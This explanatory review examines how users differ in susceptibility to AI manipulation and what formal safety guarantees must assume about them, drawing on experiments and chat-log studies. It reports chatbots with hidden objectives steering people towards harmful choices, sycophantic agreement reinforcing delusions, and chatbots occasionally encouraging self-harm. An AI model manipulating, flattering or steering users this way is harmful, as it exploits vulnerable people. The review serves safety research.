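# Individual differences and vulnerable users in guarantees against AI manipulation

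## What a guarantee against manipulation assumes about the user

A guarantee against AI manipulation is a claim, backed by a proof or a measured bound, that an AI system will not push its users into harmful acts by exploiting weaknesses in their reasoning. These systems are mostly chatbots, programs that use a large language model to reply in ordinary language. Millions of people ask them for advice about health, money and work. Any claim about a chatbot's effect on these people assumes something about how they respond to it, and they do not all respond alike. Research on individual differences in this field examines who is easier to influence, how a system can come to single those people out, and which of them a guarantee has to cover.

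The same chatbot message can harm one user and not another. Suppose a user writes that work has become unbearable, and the chatbot replies, "Hand in your notice today, because if you wait you will never leave." An engineer with savings, another job offer and twenty years of experience finds this excessive and goes back to comparing contracts. A user who has not slept for three nights, has no savings and has nobody to call resigns that morning.

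*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) found that AI replies were rated less safe when the rater knew the user was highly vulnerable. The researchers put health and finance questions to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had another language model rate the safety of each reply from 1 to 7. It rated the replies once without knowing who was asking and once with a user profile written by someone with professional experience in health care or financial advice. Without a profile, the replies scored about 5 ("safe"). With the profile of a highly vulnerable user, who had several troubles at once such as debt, isolation and chronic illness, the same replies scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). The researchers did not validate the ratings against human experts at scale, so the direction of the gap is better supported than its size.

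Those ratings concern what happens if a user acts on the advice, not how likely the user is to act on it. *Influence* is any change that a system causes in a person's beliefs, feelings or actions, good or bad. *Susceptibility* is how strongly a given person responds to a given kind of influence. *Vulnerability* is a condition, lasting or temporary, that raises either the person's susceptibility or the harm that influence can do to them. Three sleepless nights may well raise both. Pregnancy need not make anyone easier to persuade, but *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025), which introduces tests for user-specific safety, gives it as a case where an otherwise ordinary reply can endanger the user's health.

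Kempermann and colleagues class manipulation as a universal risk, one that applies to all users, and contrast it with advice whose danger varies from person to person. The resignation message suggests that they draw this line in the wrong place, because a risk can apply to everyone and still harm some people much more than others.

### Competing definitions of manipulation

Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting weaknesses in a person's reasoning. Writers on the subject roughly agree on this definition but disagree beyond it.

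*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company DeepMind, starts from a list of tactics: charming the user, making the user feel guilty, invoking the disapproval of friends, making the user doubt their own judgement, threatening to end the conversation, and playing on fears. Under the paper's definition, manipulation occurs when a person responds to a message from the system in a way that benefits the system, and does so because the message bypassed their rational deliberation, left them with a faulty belief, desire or emotion, or pressured them by attaching a penalty to refusal. Benefit can mean a better score on the objective the system's developers trained it for. The benefit condition is meant to separate systematic manipulation from plain error.

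The definition doesn't require the system to intend anything or the person to end up worse off. It therefore covers graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body, and arguably any thriller with a plot twist. Kenton and colleagues admit that it may be too broad. They accept this because, for safety purposes, they would rather know about all such cases and sort out the harmless ones afterwards.

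In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) identify four elements of manipulation in existing definitions: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. An incentive exists when changing the person would raise the system's reward in training. Intent means that the system behaves as though it were planning for that change. Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. They adopt an existing counterfactual test for harm, which is met when the person is worse off on balance than if the system had not acted.

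Incentives, intent, covertness and harm are each difficult to use in defining manipulation. A system with random settings could produce manipulative text by chance, without any incentive to do so, and other systems never act on the incentives they have. There is no agreed way to measure intent, but a definition without it also includes a system that happens on a harmful trick once while exploring. It is unclear what a person must be unaware of for manipulation to count as covert: how the system makes decisions, how it was trained, or that it is there at all. Assessing harm requires deciding which changes in a person are bad, and that decision becomes political when the changes include political opinions.

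The two papers disagree about whether open pressure counts as manipulation. Suppose a chatbot threatens to stop talking unless the user resigns, and its training rewards the result. Kenton and colleagues count this as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues treat influence that a person sees as coercion if the person does not assent to it and as persuasion if they do. On their account, manipulation seems to require something hidden. The urgency in the resignation message is visible, but the engineer notices what it is doing and the exhausted reader does not, so even whether it is covert depends on the reader.

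The same goes for harm and bypassed deliberation, which no one can identify from the text alone. Incentive and intent seem to depend more on the system, though Carroll and colleagues point out that incentive also depends on how easily the system can influence people, since it gains nothing from trying to change someone it cannot change.

Some researchers have proposed avoiding these difficulties by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object with the example of a program that chooses the order of mathematics exercises. The program is useful only if it tries to change what pupils believe. A pupil can also ask for that influence.

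### Rules about outputs and rules about effects

A developer can prohibit manipulation with an output rule or an effect rule. An output rule restricts what the system may write, for example by banning false urgency, flattery, and threats to end the conversation. An effect rule restricts what the system may do to people, and might forbid it to push any user into harm. A checklist for organisations in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) contains both kinds. Under one item, outputs should be framed to support reflection instead of pressure. Under another, people should review outputs for manipulative effects in sensitive settings.

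To enforce "no false urgency", a reviewer needs the reply and the facts. If no deadline exists, "today or never" breaks the rule, and it breaks it for the engineer and the exhausted reader alike. The reviewer needs no theory of either of them. This makes output rules cheap to check, and it is a good reason to have them. (Some of them are less self-contained than they look. The item on pressure also forbids outputs that exploit cognitive bias, and a reviewer can hardly apply that without some idea of whose bias is at stake.)

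Output rules still let some harm through. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to keep a friend off a plane by telling them about real recent crashes, which doesn't break a rule of truthfulness. In an example from *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024), nobody has a bad motive. A child asks a chatbot for help preparing food, the chatbot suggests taking a bowl, and the child puts a metal bowl in the microwave. Most adults would have picked a different bowl. The suggestion is unsafe because of who reads it, so a check of the sentence alone will miss the problem.

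An effect rule covers both cases, but applying it requires predicting what the reader will do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that without a model of the world, one can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, not how its inputs relate to outcomes. For manipulation, the relevant part of the world is a person, so an effect rule needs a human model.

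### The effect on one person

A *human model*, written h, is a formal description of how a person responds to what a system says. It might give, for every possible conversation, the probability of each thing the person could do next. H is the set of human models that a guarantee covers. The system's *policy*, π, is its rule for choosing replies over a whole conversation. The *baseline*, π0, is some reference behaviour for comparison, such as silence or a neutral answer. The *effect* of the policy on person h is then

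m(π, h) = P(harmful act | π, h) − P(harmful act | π0, h),

or in words, how much more likely h is to do a specified harmful thing under π than under the baseline. The *cap*, τ, is the largest effect that the guarantee allows.

In an invented example, the harmful act is resigning with no other income arranged. The engineer does this with probability 0.01 after a neutral answer and 0.02 after the urgent message, so m is 0.01. For the exhausted reader the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.30, so m is 0.25. If τ is 0.05, the same policy meets the cap for the engineer, but the exhausted reader's m is five times the cap. A guarantee also has to specify whether the cap applies to the average across users, the worst-affected part of the population, every listed group or each h in H. With enough users like the engineer, the policy would meet a cap on the average.

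The formula includes neither intent nor covertness, so m could in principle be measured, but it is not quite a measure of manipulation. An honest argument that leads someone to the harmful act raises m just as a trick would, so a cap on m limits any kind of influence towards the specified harms. Tricks that lead to something harmless leave m at zero.

A guarantee also depends on its baseline more than it seems to. Carroll and colleagues find it inadequate to compare people with how they were before they used the system, because people change anyway and many of the changes are good. Other researchers try to estimate how a person would have changed without the system, which requires deciding what they would have had instead. For a recommender system, the software that picks what a social media user sees, the alternative could be random posts, posts in order of time, a competitor's product or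 no platform at all. For the exhausted reader, getting no reply may itself be dangerous. A mediocre reply would then look protective compared with no reply and harmful compared with a good neutral answer, even though the reader responds to it in the same way in both comparisons.

### What a formal guarantee consists of

The essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes a guarantee as the probability of something happening, together with a reason to believe that probability. Dalrymple and colleagues divide the reason into three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* provides assurance that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, ideally as a proof, or else as an upper bound on the probability of failure. In the notation above, H supplies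 the part of the world model that concerns people, the specification requires m(π, h) to stay at or below τ, and the verifier has to establish that the policy π meets this requirement.

People are the hardest part of the world model to build. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and open to inspection. They suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours for each person, instead of predicting a single one, and having the verifier check every behaviour in the set. The set is easier to get right than a single prediction because it only has to include what the person actually does, but each added behaviour makes a proof harder because it could break the specification.

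Errors in the model also accumulate over a conversation. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one per cent per message, this lower bound falls to about 37 per cent after a hundred messages.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* sets out a research programme. Its eight worked examples range from code translation to climate control, and none concerns manipulation. The closest it comes is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, which it uses to show how hard specification is. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the world. Forbidding only advice that the system "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to extract its beliefs, which is difficult when nobody can inspect the system's workings.

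No formal guarantee against manipulation has turned up in the literature, though that is weaker than saying none exists. The closest result concerns reliance on advice. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, describes a person by one changing number, ε (no longer an error rate), the share of their behaviour that follows what an advisor tells them. The rest of the time they do what they would have done anyway. From one round to the next the number moves as

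ε(t+1) = (1 − δ) ε(t) + η (1 − ε(t)),

where η is how strongly the latest message builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. An advisor that earns reward from the user's approval profits from building reliance if the relationship lasts long enough. In Oberman's worked example the best strategy never does so in sessions of fifteen rounds and does in sessions of sixteen.

A single check at launch gives no useful bound, because the conversation then raises ε, the rate at which the person follows the advice. Keeping ε at or below a cap c throughout limits the value that a person can no longer secure by their own choices to c/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight of each round relative to the one before. This bound leaves out damage from steering that has already happened, and it is informative only when c is smaller than 1 − γ. At γ = 0.95, the figure in the worked example, that means the person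 follows the advice less than one time in twenty. For anyone more trusting, the bound exceeds everything they had to lose. Oberman leaves changes in what the person wants to future work, though much manipulation works by changing what people want.

### Which people H should contain

Even when a model describes each user by a single number, the same safeguard can leave users in very different positions. Oberman also considers wiping the advisor's memory after each session, and gives a formula for how much influence can still grow within a session. With η at 0.01 and fifteen rounds, a user who starts with no reliance can reach about 13 per cent, while one who already follows 60 per cent of the advice can reach about 65 per cent.

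Bajcsy and Fisac treat the range of people a guarantee covers as an explicit setting. Their guarantee relies on a safety filter, a component that checks each proposed output and replaces it if the system could no longer be sure of avoiding failure afterwards. They prove that an interaction that starts in a safe state will stay out of failure for every human behaviour within an assumed bound. Failure here includes only what the system itself can detect, which is a real limitation when the injury is psychological. Designers can set the bound anywhere from maximally conservative, where the person may take any available action, to what the paper calls normative, where some actions are ruled out in advance. Control engineers have long experience with the conservative end in aircraft and cars, and it often makes machines too cautious even in ordinary encounters.

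Bajcsy and Fisac mention reckless behaviour, such as taking a harmful action while aware of its consequences, as an example of what a narrower bound might exclude. That seems reasonable for a driver-assistance system. But some chatbot users who knowingly do harmful things are in crisis or have an addiction. If the bound excluded their behaviour, they would be unprotected even though the theorem would still be true.

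Leaving H unstated is still a choice, because Kempermann and colleagues observe that an evaluator who knows nothing about the user falls back on an implicit average one. H could instead contain every conceivable response, every person now alive, or the adults for whom a company designed its product. Each choice gives a different guarantee for the same chatbot, and some exclude the exhausted reader of the resignation message. Which people H should contain depends in part on how much real people differ in their susceptibility, and on whether anyone can identify the most susceptible in advance.

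## How susceptibility varies with age, cognition, expertise and emotional state

One group of users is more susceptible than another if manipulation worsens its choices more, compared with a neutral conversation. Suppose 60 per cent of anxious users and 40 per cent of calm users buy a bad product after talking to a manipulative chatbot, but 45 per cent and 25 per cent would have bought it after a neutral conversation. The manipulation adds 15 percentage points in both groups, so the anxious users are no more susceptible, even though more of them buy the product. Statisticians call a trait that changes the size of an effect a *moderator*. Detecting a moderator usually takes a much larger sample than detecting the effect itself.

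This distinction affects how to read most human experiments on AI influence, including *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which collected unusually detailed information about its participants. In the study, 233 adults talked through three invented dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned each person to financial dilemmas, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional ones, such as coping with criticism at work. Each dilemma had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product that might not exist or a habit of blaming oneself for everything. Participants rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

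One version of the chatbot tried to help. A manipulative version had a hidden objective: it earned 100 points if the person came to prefer one particular harmful option, 50 points for another harmful option and nothing for the good one. A further version had the same objective and a list of eleven psychological tactics, which made almost no difference to how often people switched. In the financial dilemmas, participants switched to a harmful option in 61.4 per cent of cases with the manipulative version and 28.3 per cent with the neutral one. In the emotional dilemmas the figures were 42.3 and 12.8 per cent. (The paper's abstract gives different financial figures from its results table, which is the source of these.)

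In Sabour and colleagues' study, manipulation raised switching rates by nearly the same amount in the financial dilemmas (33 points) as in the emotional ones (30 points), compared with the neutral version. The researchers conclude that people are more susceptible in financial matters, perhaps because they trust a machine's apparent objectivity there, but switching rates were higher in the financial dilemmas even with the neutral version.

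Their analysis of personal traits has a similar weakness. The researchers scored each harmful switch as −1, each improvement as 1 and no change as 0, then fitted a regression, which estimates how strongly each factor is associated with the score. Besides the version of the chatbot, the regression has 27 terms in each of the two domains, covering traits such as personality, age, education, work and trust in AI. None of these terms measures whether a trait strengthens or weakens the effect of manipulation, because each is estimated across the users of all three versions together, including the neutral one. Two of the 54 trait coefficients pass the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, and chance alone would produce two or three if no trait mattered.

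### Age

The coefficient for age is close to zero in both domains, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a large difference between generations. The participants' average age was about 31, and the standard error is roughly 0.01 for each year of age. Between a user of 30 and one of 70, that adds up to a margin of several tenths in either direction, while the manipulative version itself lowers the score by only about 0.6 in the financial dilemmas.

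People who worry about older users usually point to slower reasoning or to isolation, which leaves nobody to ask for a second opinion. Sabour and colleagues, citing research on the exploitation of older adults, measured social support as a possible influence on susceptibility. They found no clear relation, with a slightly negative coefficient in one domain and a slightly positive one in the other, neither reliably different from zero. If isolation is still the mechanism, age is only a proxy for it. A 75-year-old whose daughter looks over every large purchase may be safer than a 30-year-old who has just moved to a city where they know no one.

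The trial required participants to be over 18, so it included no adolescents. The usual argument for protecting them is that they care more about approval and have less practice in doubting advice. Surveys document their exposure better than their susceptibility. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 30 per cent of teenagers reported talking to an AI instead of real people for "serious conversations". Heavy use raises the total harm even if each conversation affects a teenager no more than an adult, but it does not show that teenagers are more susceptible. An ethics committee is unlikely to approve a trial that tests this by steering 15-year-olds towards harmful choices.

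### Cognitive state

Impairment, exhaustion and delusional thinking all weaken the ability to examine a claim, so it seems obvious that they make people easier to influence. But a person has to follow an argument before it can persuade them. The psychologist William McGuire built a theory of persuasion on this point in the 1960s. In its simplest form,

P(persuaded) = P(follows the message) × P(accepts it, having followed it).

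An exhausted reader may be harder to persuade than a rested one with a long argument, but easier to persuade with a short order. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an exhausted reader has a 0.3 chance of understanding a chatbot's long argument for resigning and a 0.8 chance of accepting it if they do. For a rested reader, the chances are 0.8 and 0.5. The argument then persuades the exhausted reader with probability 0.24 and the rested reader with probability 0.40. If the chatbot writes only "Resign today", both readers understand it, and the probabilities rise to 0.8 and 0.5.

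The largest experiment on persuasion by chatbots suggests that they persuade best with long arguments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, and the model tried to move them towards it in a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared eight rhetorical strategies, including telling stories and appealing to the person's moral values. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

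The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training produced about 22 claims per conversation, nearly 30 per cent of them inaccurate. Over nine minutes, that would be a claim every 25 seconds. A tired or impaired reader might get lost and stay unconvinced, or might give up checking and take the number of claims as a sign that the argument is sound. The experiment can't show which reaction is more common, partly because participants had to pass a writing test before starting.

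Sabour and colleagues' trial, which took about an hour, offers slight evidence about fatigue. In the emotional dilemmas, participants' scores fell by about 0.08 with each further dilemma, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.06). The researchers suggest that people's initial reluctance to take an AI's advice wears off, but tiredness or boredom would produce the same pattern. In the financial dilemmas, the order of the dilemmas made no difference.

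A chatbot can harm someone with delusional thinking just by agreeing with them. Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 language models endorse what a user has done. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, all of them cases where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of these cases. They also endorsed 47 per cent of a wide range of problematic actions, including deception and self-harm.

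If someone with a delusion asks for an outside opinion and gets agreement, they lose a chance to correct the delusion. Their belief may be exactly as strong as before, but the effect m can still be large because it compares the reply with a neutral answer that might have weakened the belief. However, Cheng and colleagues rely on media reports, not trials, for the claim that chatbots enable delusions, and their own experiments don't separate out people who were already losing touch with reality.

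### Expertise

An expert can recognise a chatbot's false claims and already knows many of the true ones. The second advantage may protect them more, because it leaves them little to learn from the chatbot. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccuracy seems to have been a by-product of producing many claims rather than a cause of persuasion.

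Direct evidence is weak. Before each conversation, Sabour and colleagues asked participants how familiar they were with the topic and how confident they were in their choice. Neither rating correlated with how well participants decided afterwards, and neither did education. But the researchers picked everyday purchases that need little expertise, so familiarity had little chance to help.

If ignorance makes people susceptible, AI should have its largest effects on subjects that most people know little about. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) compared three subjects in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each participant considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or one between two health supplements. About a third of them read cards with one-sided information. The others talked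 for at least five turns to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. The model is made by Google DeepMind, the researchers' employer. In half of these conversations, it was also instructed to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or false urgency.

Participants also made decisions that seemed to cost them money. They could give part of a bonus to a campaign group, stake it on their investment strategy or spend it on a trial of the supplement. The researchers explained at the end that the groups, funds and supplements were fictitious.

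The table gives odds ratios from Akbulut and colleagues for the version with instructions to manipulate. An odds ratio is the odds of an outcome after the conversation divided by the odds after reading the cards, so 1 means no difference. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Subject | Held an existing view more strongly | Switched sides | Signed a petition or asked to see an adviser | Gave up or staked money |
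|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) |
| Finance | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) |
| Health | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |

The model changed beliefs most in finance. Of the people who began with the opposing view, 65 per cent switched after talking to the version instructed to manipulate, compared with 35 per cent after reading the cards. In health, the figures were 55 and 46 per cent. The version without instructions to manipulate did worse than the cards at strengthening the views people already held about supplements (50 against 58 per cent).

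Most people are not experts on investment funds or supplements, so the idea that ignorance makes people susceptible fits the finance result but not the health result. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the cards in the health experiments, which imitated reviews from focus groups, were unusually persuasive, which makes any conversation look weaker by comparison. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less helpful on health, possibly because of its safety training. The finance and health experiments therefore differ in the baseline and the model's behaviour as well as in participants' knowledge.

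Knowing a subject is also different from being willing to overrule a chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues varied these separately in the simulated users they wrote for additional tests of the model. One kind of user is well informed but assumes that the chatbot knows much more, and so tends to accept its suggestions. Another knows very little but resists, because they see no reason to think the chatbot knows better. A test that measured only knowledge would wrongly rank the second kind as more susceptible. In the trial by Sabour and colleagues, people who trusted AI more made somewhat worse financial decisions, but this too could be chance (P = 0.09).

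### Emotional vulnerability

Distress, loneliness and attachment to a chatbot could each make people more susceptible by giving the chatbot's approval more weight. Much of the controlled evidence about approval comes from Cheng and colleagues, who studied *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to agree with or flatter users too much. In one experiment, 804 people read about a dispute and imagined being the person at fault. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some participants received replies that affirmed the user's actions, and others received replies that did not.

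On a scale from 1 to 7, affirmation raised people's belief that they had been in the right by about 2 points in the imagined disputes and 1 point in the real ones. It lowered their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship by about 1.5 and 0.5 points respectively. They also trusted the affirming chatbot more, rated its replies as better and were more willing to use it again. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the published version, covers three experiments with 2,405 people and reports that a single interaction reduced willingness to repair the relationship.

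The mechanism proposed in the preprint is that the affirming replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. A friend can supply the missing point of view, but a lonely user may hear only the chatbot's version of events. Loneliness is therefore a plausible but undemonstrated moderator. Cheng and colleagues steered participants towards low-stakes conflicts to avoid distressing them, so the experiments cover quarrels between people who are mostly all right.

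Self-esteem was one of two traits that reached statistical significance in Sabour and colleagues' regression. Participants who scored ten points higher on the self-esteem scale did about 0.2 better in the financial dilemmas, a difference roughly a third the size of the manipulative version's effect. The researchers suggest that less confident people defer to the AI instead of examining its advice. In the emotional dilemmas, the relation was weak and could easily be chance (P = 0.40), even though some of those dilemmas were about self-esteem. Emotional stability made no clear difference in either domain.

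The other significant trait was a tendency to return favours and follow social norms, which was associated with better choices in the emotional dilemmas. The best option in those dilemmas was always constructive coping, such as working out a plan and turning to others for support. People who value social norms may prefer that option whatever a chatbot tells them.

People also seem to notice influence less in emotional matters. When Sabour and colleagues asked for general impressions after the experiment, 29 per cent of those who had discussed purchases with the AI version given a list of tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. About 10 per cent of those who had discussed emotional dilemmas with it did so, which was not reliably more than with the neutral version.

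There is some evidence that crude emotional pressure backfires. In the policy conversations studied by Akbulut and colleagues, participants moved less towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it tried to make them doubt others or blame an out-group. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when it was already failing to persuade someone. Even if fear did put these participants off, they were paid volunteers discussing public policy, and a person who is already very worried about money may not dismiss a frightening message about it.

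Attachment is harder still to study in one session. Cheng and colleagues found that people wanted to return to the chatbot that affirmed them. An attachment might start this way, but the finding doesn't show what happens after months of returning. In Oberman's model of reliance, the share of advice a person follows can grow with each round, which is a reason to expect susceptibility to change over time. A user who would have ignored a piece of advice in the first week might follow it in the twentieth, without having become more gullible in general.

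### Evidence that people respond alike

Some research on persuasion suggests that individual differences matter much less than this implies. The political scientist Alexander Coppock argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) that different groups change their views in the same direction and by similar amounts when given the same political information. Supporters and opponents of a policy remain far apart after reading an argument for it, but both become somewhat more favourable. On this view, the exhausted reader and the engineer would differ more in their initial views than in how much a message changes them.

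Hackenburg and colleagues found an average effect of 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the model's position, compared with 9.4 points across all participants. This need not contradict Coppock, because part of the difference may come from the scale. Someone who already rates a policy at 90 out of 100 can move up only ten points.

The same experiment also tested personalisation. Some models received the participant's initial opinion and their reasons for it, and others were trained on these together with details such as age, gender and party. Pooled across the methods, personalisation added 0.43 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and never more than one point. If different people needed very different arguments, personalisation should have added more. However, Akbulut and colleagues cite an earlier study by Matz and colleagues, in which messages that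 AI had tailored to psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones.

Personalisation can gain little even when people differ greatly in susceptibility. If either of two messages would move one user by 5 points and another by 20, choosing between the messages for each user gains nothing, yet the second user is four times as susceptible as the first. Personalisation experiments measure how much people differ in which message works on them, but a guarantee has to cover how much they differ in how far a message moves them.

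Cheng and colleagues come closer to testing this. They report that the effect of sycophancy hardly changed when they controlled for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI, or when they allowed these traits to act as moderators. They conclude that anyone can be susceptible, and not only vulnerable or technologically naive people. The conclusion is reasonable as far as it goes, but it does not mean that everyone is *equally* susceptible. To see why, let T be 1 for people who talked to the affirming chatbot and 0 for the others, and let X be a trait measured from its average. A regression with a moderator has the form

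outcome = a + bT + dX + cTX.

The effect on a person with trait X is b + cX, so c measures how much the trait matters. The average effect is b. Because participants are randomly assigned to chatbots, b comes out about the same whether or not the regression includes the trait as a moderator, even if c is large. An average effect of 1 point on the seven-point scale could come from everyone moving by 1 point, or from half the participants moving by 2 points and the other half not at all. Cheng and colleagues note that some traits were also significant, though sycophancy remained the main influence.

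Comparing groups can also miss large individual differences because those differences may lie within each group. Suppose that in every age group, a message moves one person in ten by 50 points and the rest not at all. Every group then moves by the same average of 5 points, as Coppock's argument would predict. The exhausted reader could be among the people who move, whatever their age or party.

There are other reasons to doubt that the evidence for similar responses applies to the exploitation of distress. Political persuasion in these experiments worked mostly by supplying information. People may absorb new facts in similar ways but respond very differently to flattery or a threat to leave. Hackenburg and colleagues paid adults to discuss politics for a few minutes, and many of these participants presumably had little at stake. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone with a current physical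 or mental illness. A study is unlikely to detect a trait's effect on susceptibility if its sample includes too few people with high levels of that trait.

Still, the findings on sycophancy suggest that fragile people are not the only ones who need protection. Affirmation appeals to people's wish to be right rather than to arguments about an issue such as taxes, and it changed the judgement of ordinary adults in a single conversation. The more likely error is to assume that it affects people in a crisis about as much as it affects ordinary adults, which nobody has shown.

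### Susceptibility as a trait or a passing state

If susceptibility were a stable trait, the same people would be easiest to influence on every topic, on every day and by every method. Testing this would require influencing the same people repeatedly in different ways and checking whether the same ones are always the most susceptible. Sabour and colleagues gave each participant three dilemmas, and their regression allows for each participant's tendency to choose well or badly. However, their table of coefficients does not give the size of that tendency, which would show how consistent people were across dilemmas.

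Other results suggest that which group looks more susceptible depends on whether one measures beliefs or actions. In the experiments of Akbulut and colleagues, Indian participants strengthened their views on health and public policy less often than British and American ones, but they more often agreed to act or give up money. These comparisons combine the conversations with the cards, so they may reflect different habits of giving and signing petitions more than different responses to AI. India differed reliably from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in only five of twelve. A company may therefore learn something about British users from a test on Americans, but the same test could mislead it about users in India.

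How susceptible a person appears also depends on when their opinion is measured. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again after a month and found that between 36 and 42 per cent of the original change in opinion remained. Someone who changes their mind quickly but reverts within days may be at great risk from a chatbot that urges them to quit their job immediately, but at little risk from one that argues about tax policy.

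The evidence suggests that susceptibility depends on both the person and the situation, including the topic, the person's current state and how long they have spent with the system. Some of it is probably stable, since low self-esteem and a habit of deferring to machines both tend to last, but no trait in these experiments reliably identifies the most susceptible people. The experiments show most clearly that AI noticeably influences the average adult. They show very little about lasting impairment and severe distress, where stable differences between people could still be large.

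Describing a person by one number would require a fixed susceptibility s and a strength k for each policy, so that

m(π, h) = s(h) × k(π).

Under this formula, if the exhausted reader responds twice as strongly as the rested one to one policy, they respond twice as strongly to every policy. The two messages about resigning are a counterexample. If a neutral answer leads neither reader to resign, the effect on the exhausted reader is 0.6 times the effect on the rested reader for the long argument (0.24 against 0.40) and 1.6 times for the blunt order (0.8 against 0.5). No single value of s for each reader gives both ratios. Oberman's reliance number represents relationships better because it changes from round to round, but it is also the same for every topic and kind of message.

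A human model h can be more than a single number and can include the person's condition at the time. An engineer after three sleepless nights then needs a different model from the same engineer on an ordinary morning, and the set H must contain both models for the guarantee to hold on both days.

Whether susceptibility is a lasting trait or a passing state changes how many people a guarantee leaves out. Suppose 2 per cent of users are highly susceptible on any given day, and a company's guarantee covers only the other 98 per cent. If susceptibility is a trait, the same 2 per cent are unprotected all year. If it is a state that each user has a 2 per cent chance of being in each day, independently of other days, a user's chance of getting through the year without an unprotected day is 0.98^365, or less than one in a thousand. In practice, susceptible days cluster and some people have far more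 of them than others, so the share of users who are unprotected at some point in the year lies between these two extremes. But a company that screened its users in January and protected only those it identified would still miss many of the people who needed protection in June.

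## Severe cases among users of deployed chatbots

Experiments on susceptibility have mostly left out people in serious distress, so the evidence about them comes from records of ordinary chatbot use. Researchers have closely read the chats of a few badly affected people, and AI companies have searched far more chats for warning signs.

### Chat logs from 19 people who reported harm

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Many belonged to a support group for such users, and others had appeared in news stories. The researchers left out logs with no signs of delusion. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

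One user asked about physics, received a mistaken explanation, came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future, and decided to notify space agencies. Another was writing a screenplay and fell in love with the chatbot after it played one of the characters. A user who believed that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

The researchers wrote 28 codes for what a message might contain, 18 for the chatbot's messages and 10 for the user's. The codes cover sycophancy, romantic or friendly attachment, self-harm and violence, delusional content, and the user's mental health. A language model scored messages from 0 to 10 on each code that applied to them, and a message counted if it scored at least 7 or 9, depending on the code.

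More than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in at least one way, but this category is broad. It includes telling users that they or their ideas had grand significance (37.5 per cent of chatbot messages) and summarising what the user had just said (36.3 per cent), which good listeners also do. More than 45 per cent of all messages showed signs of delusion. The chatbots endorsed delusional ideas in about 29 per cent of their messages, and the users in 15.5 per cent of theirs. Chatbots usually write longer messages than people, which may explain part of that gap.

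These rates are probably too high. To check the language model, people rated ten flagged messages and ten random ones for each code. The model flagged 49 of the 280 random messages. The raters agreed with 19 of these and found six cases that the model had missed, for a total of 25. Accuracy also varied by code. Across both sets of messages, raters confirmed 13 of 14 flags for a chatbot implying that it was sentient, but only 4 of 13 for grand significance.

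Two researchers read every message the model had flagged as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 suicidal and 82 violent ones. Only three users had sent five or more of the suicidal messages, and two had sent five or more of the violent ones. Within three messages of a suicidal one, the chatbot acknowledged the user's pain in 66.2 per cent of cases and discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4 per cent. It encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 per cent, or about seven cases. The researchers did not check all of these replies by hand. In the validation sample, raters confirmed only three of ten flags for facilitating self-harm, and at that rate about two of the seven cases would be real.

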